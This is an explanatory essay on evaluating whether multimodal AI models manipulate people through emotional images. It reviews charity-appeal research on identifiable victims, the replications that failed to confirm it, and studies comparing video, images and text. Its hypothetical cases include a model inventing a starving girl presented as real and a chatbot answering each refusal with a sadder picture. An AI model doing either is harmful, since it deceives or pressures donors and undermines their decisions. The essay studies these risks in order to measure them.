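# Testing whether AI models can manipulate people with emotional images

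## What such a test would have to measure

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces images, audio or video as well as text. Such a model can do most of a charity fundraiser's job by itself. It can write an appeal about a famine, generate a picture of a hungry child to go beside the text, and ask the reader for ten dollars. To test whether a model can manipulate people this way, researchers have to find out whether the picture changes what people believe or give, which they can do with established experimental methods. They also have to decide whether the change came about in an objectionable way, and that judgment depends on a definition of manipulation that philosophers still dispute.

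The model in this example may do up to three jobs. It makes the image. It may also choose images for a particular viewer, for example by picking the photograph of the toddler from a hundred real ones for a woman who has mentioned her grandchildren. And it may hold a conversation, showing a picture, reading the reply and showing another. A charity could use a model for any one of these alone. A poster designer, for example, needs only the image, so the model never interacts with a donor.

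The risks differ from job to job. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) ranked the mechanisms of AI persuasion by how likely each is to damage a person's reasoning. They ranked deception highest, and included under it the ability to generate realistic content that carries no mark of its origin. Personalisation ranked lowest because fitting a sound argument to its audience does no harm in itself, though it can make a bad tactic more effective, such as fearmongering aimed at someone prone to anxiety. Conversation worries them because a model can adjust to each reply and move a person in steps too small to notice. They considered only text and left the combination of images with emotional appeals to later work, so applying their ranking to images is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

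The picture, the choice of picture, and the conversation each need a separate comparison. Researchers measure the added effect of an emotional picture by swapping it for a neutral one and keeping the words the same. They would measure the effect of the choice by comparing a picture picked for this viewer with one picked for somebody else, and the effect of the conversation by showing the same picture without the chat.

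### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. El-Sayed and colleagues add that the person must be able, at least in theory, to resist it. Coercion doesn't meet that condition because it works through incentives nobody could be expected to refuse, such as a threat of bodily harm. A fundraising chatbot is unlikely to coerce anyone in this way.

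They divide persuasion into two forms. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Under their full definition, an output is manipulative only if it is likely to change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of the decision. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation, but someone can also manipulate a person by playing on their emotions without creating any false beliefs. They concede that the two forms of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

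Philosophers have not settled on one definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most of the proposed definitions into three families, and each gives a different result for the child appeal.

- *Bypassing reason.* One popular version holds that manipulation is hidden influence. A large photograph of a starving child above a donation button hides nothing, so it passes. But guilt trips and nagging are not hidden either, and most people call them manipulative.
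- *Trickery.* The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, which can be a false belief, attention fixed on the wrong thing, or an emotion that does not suit the situation. Here everything depends on whether the picture is true and the pity fits.
- *Pressure.* The manipulator makes refusal costly without going as far as coercion. A single poster hardly does this. A chatbot that answers every "no" with a sadder picture might.

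Some philosophers give up on a definition altogether and treat manipulation as a matter of resemblance to clear cases, with no sharp edge.

A further difficulty with AI is that many accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to intend something. Suppose a developer builds a system that tries thousands of pictures and keeps whichever ones bring in the most money. It may well settle on pictures that would count as manipulative if a person had chosen them, though nobody did. Noggle lists several ways to respond. One can drop the requirement of intent, deny that the system manipulates, call its influence merely "manipulation-like", or follow the philosopher Michael Klenk and define manipulation by carelessness about whether an influence shows people real reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by what an output is likely to do, so a researcher can test for it without first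 deciding whether a model intends anything.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can harm a donor in two ways. Process harm is the damage to the person's autonomy, which occurs even if the donation turns out well. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does, such as giving away rent money or donating to a fraud. In El-Sayed and colleagues' scheme, manipulation always involves some process harm, but both rational and manipulative persuasion can cause outcome harm. For example, honest advice about diet can trigger an eating disorder.

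Not everyone at Google DeepMind, where most of that group worked, defines manipulation the same way. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes it as tricking people into harmful choices, and contrasts a model that gives someone facts for a good health decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad one. These examples differ in both process and outcome, so they leave unclassified the case that matters most for charity, a dishonest picture that leads to a good deed. EU law also looks mainly to outcomes. The wider definition suits this subject better, because a definition based on harmful outcomes would not cover a fake picture of a child that raised money for a competent charity.

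*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a large text-only study, uses a proxy to measure each of the two harms. The proxy for process harm is propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. The proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions change after exposure, compared with a control group. The paper defines this as "persuasive" efficacy, since a person who changes their mind after talking to a model may have been moved by its honest arguments as well as by its tricks. Elsewhere it uses the term "manipulative" efficacy, which is easy to misread as a count of people who were manipulated.

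Measuring propensity is also difficult because someone must define what counts as a tactic. In Akbulut and colleagues' list, an appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger. But an appeal to guilt counts if it makes people feel that they are acting badly by doing nothing, even if everything it says is true. Read literally, the guilt definition covers many truthful famine appeals. A researcher who used this list on charity pictures could therefore report a high rate of manipulation mostly because of how that one definition is worded.

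### Whether an emotional picture can be a reason

That oddity in the list reflects a real dispute. On one view, emotional appeals bypass or overpower reasoning. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom El-Sayed and colleagues follow, distinguishes influences that work outside a person's awareness from those that stir up a feeling the person notices but that conflicts with their considered judgement. A picture of one child could do either. Anyone defending the use of such a picture also has to explain the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one specific person in need than to anonymous or statistical victims. Showing one victim's face doesn't make the famine worse, so if it brings in more money, something other than the size of the need is influencing donors.

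The other view is that feeling is part of how people recognise reasons. Someone who reads that children are starving and feels nothing has arguably failed to take it in, and a true photograph may correct that. Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that graphic pictures of smoking's effects are not obviously manipulative even when they tell the viewer nothing new, and neither is asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour. On this view, an emotional appeal can go wrong by prompting a feeling that doesn't fit the situation. The LibreTexts textbook page *Legitimate Appeals to Emotion* gives the example that weeks of grief make sense when a loved one dies, but not when the neighbour's gerbil does.

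At least one AI developer has written this second view into its rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats appeals to emotion as legitimate when they are "accurate and relevant". The rule covers only what Claude asserts on its own behalf. A picture Claude makes for somebody else's campaign falls under separate rules on avoiding harm, so the same image can be held to different standards depending on whether Claude is making its own case or someone else's.

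A test would need to spell out what makes an emotional appeal relevant. *Emotional Appeal*, a page on Fallacy Files, a reference site about bad arguments, explains this using charity photographs. Pity for a hungry child can be a good reason to act, but the appeal fails if the requested act has too little to do with what aroused the pity, as when a donation mostly pays for more fundraising. The page also criticises appeals meant to change beliefs more strongly than appeals meant to prompt action. This distinction matters for measurement because the same photograph might reasonably move someone to give but be very poor evidence that hunger is rising or that the charity is good at relieving it.

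The second view is more convincing, mainly because the first would condemn most public health warnings. But Noggle fairly objects that the second view leaves the original question open, because one still has to say which emotional appeals are rational. Testers can check whether an appeal is true and relevant, but proportion is much harder to judge because nobody has a scale for the right amount of pity. A true picture can also mislead if it is unrepresentative, as may happen when a model picks the most harrowing of a hundred genuine photographs.

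Two versions of the child appeal can be equally effective even though only one deceives readers. One uses a recent photograph of a real girl in a district where the charity works, and tells her story accurately. In the other, the model has invented the girl, her name and her village, and the caption presents her as real. If 100 of every 1,000 readers give when the text appears with a neutral picture, and 140 give when it appears with either picture of a girl, the two versions have the same efficacy. But donors who saw the invented girl believe they are helping a child who does not exist. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, that version is a clear candidate for manipulation, because it misrepresents information on which people base a decision. This holds even if the famine is real and the money feeds somebody, because those facts concern the outcome and not the process by which readers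 were persuaded. It also holds if nobody gives, because the model still tried to deceive them.

In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) told American adults that they might win $100 and asked how much of it they would give to an effective poverty charity. Some first read an emotional appeal with a photograph of a single child. Others read a philosophical argument based on Peter Singer's claim that anyone who would save a child drowning in a shallow pond should also help distant children in need. People who saw no appeal pledged $35.66 on average, compared with $45.51 in the photograph group and $41.83 in the argument group. The difference between the photograph and argument groups was small enough to be due to chance, so a researcher who saw only the rise in pledges could not have told which group had read the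 argument.

### The vocabulary of an experiment

The same study serves to explain the terms that researchers use for such results.

*Random assignment* means that participants are assigned by chance to what they see. Lindauer and colleagues had about 200 people in each group, so generous and stingy people should be spread fairly evenly across the groups, and any later difference in giving is probably due to the appeal. Comparing people who clicked on a sad picture with people who scrolled past it would be less reliable, because the two groups might already differ in generosity.

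The *control group* gets no appeal, or a neutral one, and serves as the comparison. In this study, this group went straight to the donation question, so the $9.85 difference between it and the photograph group measures the combined effect of the photograph and its accompanying words. Measuring the added effect of the image would require a group that read the same words beside a neutral picture.

An *attitude outcome* is a stated belief or opinion, usually a rating. A *behavioural outcome* is something a participant does that involves giving something up, such as pledging part of a possible prize. The two can diverge. The photograph group rated its sympathy for children in severe poverty at 3.95 on average and the control group at 4.09, with no significant difference across the groups, but the photograph group gave more. A study that measured only sympathy would have found no effect from the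 appeal.

In the photograph group, 86.5% of people pledged something, compared with 80.6% of the control group. That is a gap of 5.9 *percentage points* (the difference between the two percentages). With groups of this size, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

An *odds ratio* compares the odds in two groups, which here means the number of people who gave for each person who did not. The photograph group had about 173 givers to 27 non-givers, or 6.4 to 1. The control group had 158 to 38, or 4.2 to 1. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference. The share of givers was only about 7% higher in the photograph group, so the ratio does not mean that people in that group were 50% more likely to give. Odds ratios overstate differences in likelihood whenever the behaviour is common.

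The *standardised effect*, written *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. Here it is $9.85 divided by $32.78 (the control group's standard deviation), or about 0.3. Because the dollars cancel out, researchers can compare this figure with one from a study that used rupees or a seven-point scale. But *d* only compares averages. Pledges in this study bunched at $0, $50 and $100, so the average increase of about $10 may well have come from a minority who moved up a whole step, while most people pledged what they would have pledged anyway.

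## The single-child charity appeal and its replications

Lindauer and colleagues based their photograph appeal on charities' long-trusted practice of showing one child and telling that child's story. The best-known test of this practice is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). An experimenter approached people sitting alone in the student centre of a Pennsylvania university and paid them five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology. Along with the money, the experimenter gave them an envelope and a letter inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children for hunger relief in Africa, so any gift reduced what they took home.

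Some people got a letter with a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others got only figures, such as three million children short of food in Malawi and 11 million Ethiopians in need of immediate food aid. Readers of the Rokia letter gave $2.83 on average, while readers of the figures gave $1.17. The standardised effect (*d*) was nearly 0.9, which is very large for a change in one page of text.

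The two letters differed in more than the picture. According to the Rokia letter, any donation would go to Rokia herself, though the gifts actually went to Save the Children. One group therefore thought it was helping a particular girl, and the other a cause, so it is unclear how much the photograph contributed to the gap in donations.

Half of the 121 people in this experiment first read a short lesson on the identifiable victim effect. It used the example of "Baby Jessica", a toddler who fell down a well in Texas and whose family received over $700,000 from the public. The lesson narrowed the gap between the two appeals by reducing gifts to Rokia to $1.36, while gifts in response to the figures hardly changed, at $1.26.

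Participants may have taken the lesson as a hint to give Rokia less. Small and colleagues tested this with 99 more people, some of whom read that people react "more" to specific victims, while others read that people react "less" to statistics. Average gifts stayed between $1.00 and $1.43 with either wording. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because everyone in that experiment read some version of the lesson, and either version could have come across as a hint.

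The next experiment left out the lesson and had 159 participants. The letter about Rokia alone raised an average of $2.38, and the letter with only the figures raised $1.14. A letter with both raised $1.43, so adding true information about the size of the famine cut the average gift by almost a dollar. In the last experiment, 165 people did one of two warm-up tasks before reading a letter. Among those who read about Rokia, people who had described their feelings about words such as "baby" gave an average of $2.34, and people who had worked through arithmetic problems gave $1.19. Those who read the figures gave about $1.50 after either task.

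The single child raised more money mainly among people who were not thinking about numbers, which gives some support to the view that emotional pictures bypass reasoning. But Small and colleagues don't call the larger gift a mistake. Nobody knows the correct amount to give a hungry stranger, and people could just as well have become consistent by giving more to the millions instead of less to the child.

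### Identifying a victim without a picture

A victim can be specific without being described. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, gave 76 students $10 each and then had half of them lose it by drawing a card. Students who kept their money could share it with a student who had lost theirs. Some drew their recipient's number before deciding how much to share, and others knew they would draw it just afterwards. The number revealed nothing about the person, yet students who had already drawn it gave $3.42, while those who had not gave $2.12.

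The same researchers then ran a real appeal at an airport and shopping centres around Pittsburgh, asking 234 people to donate from a $5 payment towards a house for one of four needy families. Everyone read the same brief descriptions of the families, and nobody learned which one would get the house. People gave $2.93 on average when they read that the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 when they read that it would choose later. The difference was only just statistically significant. If the result is right, part of the apparent effect of a child's photograph may come simply from the child being a definite person.

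Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, came closer to separating the photograph from everything else. They asked 247 students in Jerusalem to imagine contributing to a drug for one sick child or for a group of eight. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases, and the students read progressively more about the children. Their average hypothetical gifts, in shekels, were:

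| What readers learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing personal | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| Age | 26.45 | 46.97 |
| Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 |
| Age, name and picture | 83.90 | 43.48 |

Gifts to the single child were significantly higher than gifts to an anonymous child only when the appeal included a picture. However, most of the increase already appeared when the appeal gave the child's name without a picture. Adding the picture raised gifts by about 11 shekels more, a difference that could easily be chance, since each group had only about 30 people and gifts varied widely. The picture made no difference to gifts for the eight children.

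Kogut and Ritov also ran a version with real money, in which 78 students could give from a ten-shekel payment or add more of their own. Students asked to help one child gave 6.37 shekels on average, while those asked to help a group of eight gave 3.22. Both groups of students saw names and pictures, so the experiment compares one victim with many and doesn't measure the effect of adding a picture.

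### Why one child might raise more money

The most popular explanation is sympathy. Kogut and Ritov asked 112 students to rate how "worried, upset and sad" the story had made them on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.3 for a single child with a name and picture and 3.96 for an anonymous single child, but identifying the group of eight made no difference. More distressed students also offered more money, though the correlation was modest (0.30). Ratings of "sympathy and compassion" did not predict gifts. Kogut and Ritov left open whether the distress was concern for the child or a wish to stop feeling bad.

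The evidence for sympathy is weaker in the Rokia experiment. People who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the figures. Feelings and gifts were more closely related among those who read about her without the lesson (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but with about 30 people per group, a gap that size is weak evidence of a real difference.

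Vividness may also explain the identifiable victim effect, since a face, a name and a story are concrete, and concrete cases tend to influence people more than tables of figures do. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) tested this in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* by asking people to rate how important it was to prevent various deaths. They found little sign that vivid detail mattered. Kogut and Ritov replied that those participants had judged several victims in a row, which may have weakened the effect of any one of them.

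In Jenni and Loewenstein's ratings, the share of the people at risk who could be saved mattered most. They gave the example of a plane crash. Before the crash, 120 expected deaths are a tiny fraction of the millions who fly, but afterwards they are 120 out of the 120 on board. Similarly, a few dollars may seem to solve most of Rokia's problem and almost none of Ethiopia's. This may be the most sensible of the three explanations from the donor's point of view, but it depends on the donor believing that five dollars will rescue Rokia, which is mistaken if the charity pools its donations.

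The share of the problem can't fully explain the effect. Kogut and Ritov held it constant by making the drug available to all eight children or to none, and the single child still did better. In *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016) suggested that several factors work together, including how easily donors picture the victim, how much good they expect to do and what they feel.

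### The size of the average effect

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 studies and found an average effect of *r* = .05. Here *r* is the correlation between the kind of victim people read about and how much they helped. Its square, 0.25%, is the share of the variation in helping associated with the kind of victim. The effect was more reliable when appeals had certain features, one of which was a photographed child suffering from poverty, like Rokia.

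An effect of this size needs a very large experiment. For two groups of equal size, *d* is about twice *r* when *r* is small, so .05 becomes 0.10. If each group has *n* people, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*), measured in standard deviations. Researchers normally call a difference significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark (80% *power*), the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.84, and rearranging gives:

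*n* per group = 2 × 7.84 / *d*²

Reliably detecting an effect of *d* = 0.10 takes about 1,570 people per group, or more than 3,100 to compare two appeals. Halving the effect quadruples the number needed. The first Rokia experiment had about 30 people per group, so it would have only about a 7% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10. Such a small experiment can reach significance only when the measured difference is large, so if journals prefer significant results, the published differences will tend to be too big.

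Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with a method that adjusts for such selective publication. They found moderate evidence of it, and their corrected estimate was *r* = .002. If that estimate is right, the effect is practically indistinguishable from zero, since a study would need nearly a million people per group to detect it.

### The replications

The same three researchers also repeated the Rokia study in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024). FORRT's atlas of replications lists only this attempt on its page for *Sympathy and callousness* and classes it as failed. Maier and colleagues reported a partial eta squared of .000, with a 95% confidence interval from .000 to .003. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in donations associated with the type of appeal, after excluding variation explained by the experiment's other factors.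 In the original experiment, it was .06, averaged over people with and without the lesson.

So the replication rules out anything like the original result, but not Lee and Feeley's average. Their *r* of .05 corresponds to .0025, which is just inside the interval.

Maier and colleagues asked people how much they would give but didn't collect any money, which may have contributed to the null result. People lose nothing by naming a large hypothetical sum, and if almost everyone does so whichever letter they read, the two averages will be close together. But this is a weak explanation on its own, because Kogut and Ritov found their effect with hypothetical donations in two of their three experiments.

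Other researchers also failed to replicate Kogut and Ritov's second experiment. They recruited 2,003 Americans online, kept 1,835 for the analysis, and found that neither a name and picture nor a single victim raised hypothetical gifts, or even distress. They had capped gifts at $5, and the average was around $3, so the cap may have hidden some differences. Participants still offered less to identified children described as Russian than to those described as American (*d* = 0.24).

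*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) isolated the effect of a picture more cleanly. In the first study, nearly a thousand Americans read a kindergarten's request for money to buy Christmas presents for 20 poor children, and some also saw a photograph of a little girl from one of the families. Those who saw the photograph said they would give $64.20 on average, compared with $72.64 among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across five studies with 7,996 people, details about a child changed what readers felt but did not raise the amount they said they would give.

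Moche and colleagues also found that people donated more when asked to rate their feelings before deciding how much to give. Kogut and Ritov had used that order in their real-money experiment. The order did not necessarily favour the single child, but researchers probably can't ask about emotion first and then assume that the question didn't affect the donation.

Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, likewise found no difference in donations, volunteering or policy support between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

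All of these participants knew they were taking part in research. *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving* (Lesner and Rasmussen, 2014) tested the effect in letters to 25,797 previous donors on a charity's own mailing list. The letter about one identifiable victim did not raise significantly more than the letter about statistical victims. Because the letters asked for real money, this result makes it even harder to blame the failed replications on hypothetical gifts.

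A mailing of that size can still miss a difference that matters to a fundraiser. Suppose 5% of recipients normally donate and a better letter raises this to 5.5%. That is 10% more donors, but because nearly everyone gives nothing under either letter, *d* is only about 0.02. Detecting it would take roughly 30,000 people per group. So Lesner and Rasmussen's result is good evidence against anything like the doubling in the Rokia experiment, but much weaker evidence against a small gain.

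René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam reached a similar conclusion in a working paper that checked which findings about charitable giving hold up in independent tests, as reported in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026). About 60% of replications agreed with the original study. Bekkers and colleagues list the identifiable victim effect among the failures, citing field experiments and a registered report, which is a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

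### Sad faces and happy faces

Changing only the expression on a child's face comes much closer to measuring the added effect of an emotional image than comparing Rokia with a page of figures, which changes many things at once. For *The Face of Need* (2009), Small and Verrochi photographed a boy and a girl in a kindergarten classroom looking sad, happy and neutral, and put the pictures on fliers for children's cancer research. They gave each of 151 people one flier and $10 to keep or donate.

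People who saw a sad face gave $2.49 on average, compared with $1.37 for a happy face and $1.38 for a neutral one. The sad face raised more money because more people donated, 77.4% compared with about 52% for each of the other faces. Among donors, the amounts given did not differ significantly.

Small and Verrochi attributed this to *emotional contagion*, in which people catch a feeling from someone else's expression. In a second experiment, people who saw the sad face felt sadder and more sympathetic towards the child. When asked what had caused their sympathy, participants ranked the child's expression below the child's age and health and their own sympathetic nature. They gave the expression about the same importance whichever face they had seen, so they seem not to have noticed its effect. A photograph may therefore count as hidden influence even when people can plainly see it.

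The effect also depended on how carefully people read. In a third experiment, 483 people saw the boy looking either sad or happy, and half of them also read that he had advanced cancer. Everyone had to remember a number throughout, either two digits or seven. Among people remembering two digits, the sad face produced more sympathy than the happy one without the story (3.34 against 2.52 on a seven-point scale), but not with it (3.56 against 3.64). People remembering seven digits felt more sympathy when the boy looked sad, whether or not they had read the story. So the expression seems to matter most to people who have little to read or little attention to spare. But Small and Verrochi measured only sympathy in this experiment, so it does not show that the story would have removed the difference in donations.

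Later, larger-scale work did not find the gain in donations. Kang, Leliveld and Ferraro (2022), in *The impact of facial emotional expression on the effectiveness of charitable advertisements*, ran five studies with 2,141 people. Sad faces again increased sympathy, but they also made viewers suspect the charity of trying to manipulate them. Donations rose with sympathy and fell with suspicion, and overall the facial expression made no difference to how much people gave.

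Kang and colleagues attribute the null result to sympathy and suspicion cancelling out. That is plausible, but they controlled which face people saw, not how suspicious people felt. People who had already decided to keep the money might have called the advertisement manipulative to justify it, which would produce the same correlation between suspicion and giving less. Ratings of suspicion also do not measure manipulation, since people may suspect an honest charity and fail to suspect a skilled dishonest one.

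The sad faces did lower people's opinion of the campaign, because suspicion tended to outweigh sympathy when they judged it. The effect was smaller when the picture was less prominent. *Facial Emotion in Charity Ads* (Koutsoupia, 2026), a summary of this research for fundraisers, suggests that charities use neutral expressions or show good results instead, which may protect their reputation without necessarily reducing donations.

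## The same message in words, pictures and video

Small and Verrochi changed only the expression in the photograph on their fliers. Other researchers have presented the same message in different media to find out whether people respond more strongly to pictures or video than to words alone. If they do, text-only tests will underestimate how persuasive multimodal models can be.

### Believing an event and agreeing with its message

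*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run in spring 2021 with 7,609 Americans. The first used 48 professionally made political adverts on subjects such as healthcare and the minimum wage. The second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19, including a news segment on testing and a demonstration of handwashing. For each of three or four messages, participants were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript or see nothing. The transcripts included every spoken word and described the important visuals, so readers got roughly the same information as viewers.

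One clip showed Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free tuition at public colleges. Viewers and readers rated how strongly they believed Sanders had said this. Everyone, including the control group, also rated how far they agreed that tuition should be free.

Compared with the transcripts, the videos raised belief that the events had happened by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second. They raised agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11. Across the 72 clips, the smallest gain in belief was larger than the largest gain in agreement. The statistical model pulled the estimates for individual clips towards the average, so this separation was probably less clear in the raw results.

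The answers to both questions count as attitude outcomes, but one can change without the other. A voter can doubt that the Sanders quotation is genuine and still like the idea of free tuition. A video of an invented girl might make charity donors surer that she exists without increasing donations, and a test that counted only donations would miss the deception.

The videos did persuade people, although their advantage over transcripts on agreement was small. Compared with seeing nothing, reading a transcript raised agreement by 0.07 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second, which puts the total effect of a video at roughly 0.15 and 0.25. Wittenberg and colleagues estimate that as much as half of the video's effect came from something other than the information in the clip.

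Belief probably matters more when the message is an accusation. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), 2,085 people saw fabricated evidence of scandals involving sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos substantially damaged reputations, but the text-only fakes did not. One explanation is that people mostly need to know whether a scandal happened to judge it, whereas knowing that Sanders said something gives them little reason to agree with it. Charity appeals fall in between. Donors have little reason to give if they doubt that a child exists, but they may not give even if they are sure of it.

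Wittenberg and colleagues used only authentic clips, and video may not have the same advantage when the material is deceptive. In two experiments with 874 and 733 people, Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart (2025), in *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?*, found that misleadingly edited videos were no more credible than false text or false images. ("Cheapfakes" are deceptions made with simple methods, such as giving real footage a false context.)

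### AI-made video and pictures

*Let's Get Reel* (2026) tests AI-made video more directly. Political scientists who study foreign policy often ask people to read a vignette, a short description of an imagined situation, and then say what their government should do. *Let's Get Reel* compared such a vignette with three longer treatments: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, and the long text alone.

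The video did not produce the strongest emotions or the largest changes in policy preferences, although the researchers had expected it to. Its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. All three long versions beat the short vignette on every measure except attentiveness. Anyone comparing only the video with the vignette might have credited the video for an effect that a longer text could produce just as well.

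Statistically indistinguishable effects can still differ. By the formula used earlier for the identifiable victim effect, reliably detecting the 0.08 advantage in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment would take about 2,450 people per group if each person saw one message. Surveys rarely have that many people for each version. The result is good evidence that AI video isn't far more persuasive than text, but it doesn't rule out a small advantage. The good result for text with images also doesn't establish that the images helped, because that version only narrowly beat the video, which did no better than plain text.

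*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) compared text, AI-made still images and misused real video in an experiment with 982 Americans. Participants read mocked-up news articles. One falsely blamed a missile for the 2014 disappearance of Malaysian airliner MH370, and the other reported an invented peace deal between Putin and Zelenskyy. The medium made no difference to how credible participants found the MH370 story. For the Ukraine story, they found the video more credible than the text and, by a smaller margin, than the AI image. Hameleers and van der Meer also measured emotions and found no difference between the media for either story.

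The experiment was small for this purpose. It had nine groups, and each medium appeared in two of them, one with a fact-check and one without. If the groups were equal in size, about 220 people saw each medium, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations or more. Wittenberg and colleagues found an advantage in belief for video of almost exactly this size, so the null result for MH370 is only weak evidence against such an effect.

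The data also date from December 2023, and image generators have improved a great deal since then, so the weak results for AI images may be a poor guide to pictures from current models. The video result is less dated because the clips were real footage placed in a false context. In 2023 a forger had to find a clip that fit the lie, but current models can generate one. The result may also change depending on whether viewers recognise a picture as AI-made and how they react to an AI label.

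### Fast pictures and slow arguments

Ciccarone (2025), in *An Image is Worth 40.38 Words*, argues that the balance between pictures and words depends on how long people pay attention. Ciccarone trained a model on more than 15,000 televised campaign adverts to predict each advert's party sponsor from either its images or its words, then applied the model to television news. The first image of a news video carried as much partisan information as 15 seconds of speech, or about 40 words, hence the paper's title. As the excerpts got shorter, the model's predictions from words worsened much faster than its predictions from images.

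To see whether viewers respond similarly, Ciccarone ran an experiment with 3,430 Americans, roughly half Republicans and half Democrats. It used Fox News and MSNBC reports on the same court hearing about a Texas immigration law. An AI-generated voice read each network's script, and the pictures showed only immigration scenes, with the channel logos removed. Ciccarone paired each script with each network's pictures, making four combinations, so some people heard the MSNBC script over Fox pictures. Each combination had a version of about 30 seconds and one of about two minutes.

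The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of switching from MSNBC to Fox material. Negative emotions here are fear, anger and disgust. For the donation measure, participants decided whether to give a pro-immigrant charity part of a $25 lottery prize if they won.

| Outcome | Fox pictures, 30 seconds | Fox pictures, 2 minutes | Fox narration, 30 seconds | Fox narration, 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
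| Negative emotions | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Anti-immigration views | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Choosing to donate | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Four of these effects are statistically significant. The Fox pictures increased negative emotions at both lengths and reduced donations in the short clips. The Fox narration made views on immigration more restrictive, but only in the long clips and mainly among Democrats. The pictures had no significant effect on those views at either length.

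The donation result is closest to a charity appeal, but it is fairly fragile. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no choice is at most 0.5, so a fall of 0.09 standard deviations is less than five percentage points. The effect went the other way in the longer clips, though that could easily be chance. Everyone also rated their emotions before deciding about the donation, and Moche and colleagues' result suggests this may have affected the choice.

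Earlier work on news photographs found similar results. In *A Clearer Picture* (2015), Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues showed people images and text from war reporting, either separately or in matching and mismatched pairs. Images had stronger effects than text when each appeared alone. When they appeared together, people's opinions followed the text regardless of the picture, but their stated intentions to act depended on the picture. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that effects on attitudes and behaviour also differed in text-only conversations with AI.

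But pictures don't always influence behaviour more than words do. The journalism site NewsLab describes a later experiment by Powell and colleagues (2018), in which 923 Dutch adults either read an article or watched a video about refugees. The readers had stronger intentions to help by sharing the story, signing a petition or donating.

The proposed mechanism is that people process pictures quickly and automatically, and text slowly and deliberately. Two experiments in *Framing fast and slow* partly supported this. Manipulating how people processed the news produced the expected difference between visuals and text, but the evidence from differences between individuals was less clear.

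### Whether length of exposure explains the difference

These studies agree about attitudes more than they first seem to. Wittenberg and colleagues found that video was little more persuasive than a transcript, and Ciccarone found that changing the pictures had no measurable effect on views on immigration. The studies conflict more clearly about emotion. Ciccarone's pictures changed what people felt, but Hameleers and van der Meer found that the choice of medium made no difference to emotions, and *Let's Get Reel* found that AI video had no special emotional power.

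The researchers compared different things, which may explain much of this. Hameleers and van der Meer compared one medium with another, while Ciccarone compared two sets of pictures, chosen from broadcasts at opposite ends of the partisan range. Viewers may well react differently to frightening and sympathetic pictures of migrants even if pictures in general are no more emotional than words. By contrast, there is no particular reason to expect a picture illustrating a peace deal to frighten anyone.

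Length of exposure is another possible explanation, but Ciccarone's experiment can't separate it from content. The short clips contained only the host's introduction, while the long ones also included a reporter's detailed account. People who watched for two minutes therefore had more time to think and heard more information. The longer narration may have changed their views because the added information was more persuasive. A fairer test would present the same facts at different speeds, or repeat the introduction until it filled two minutes.

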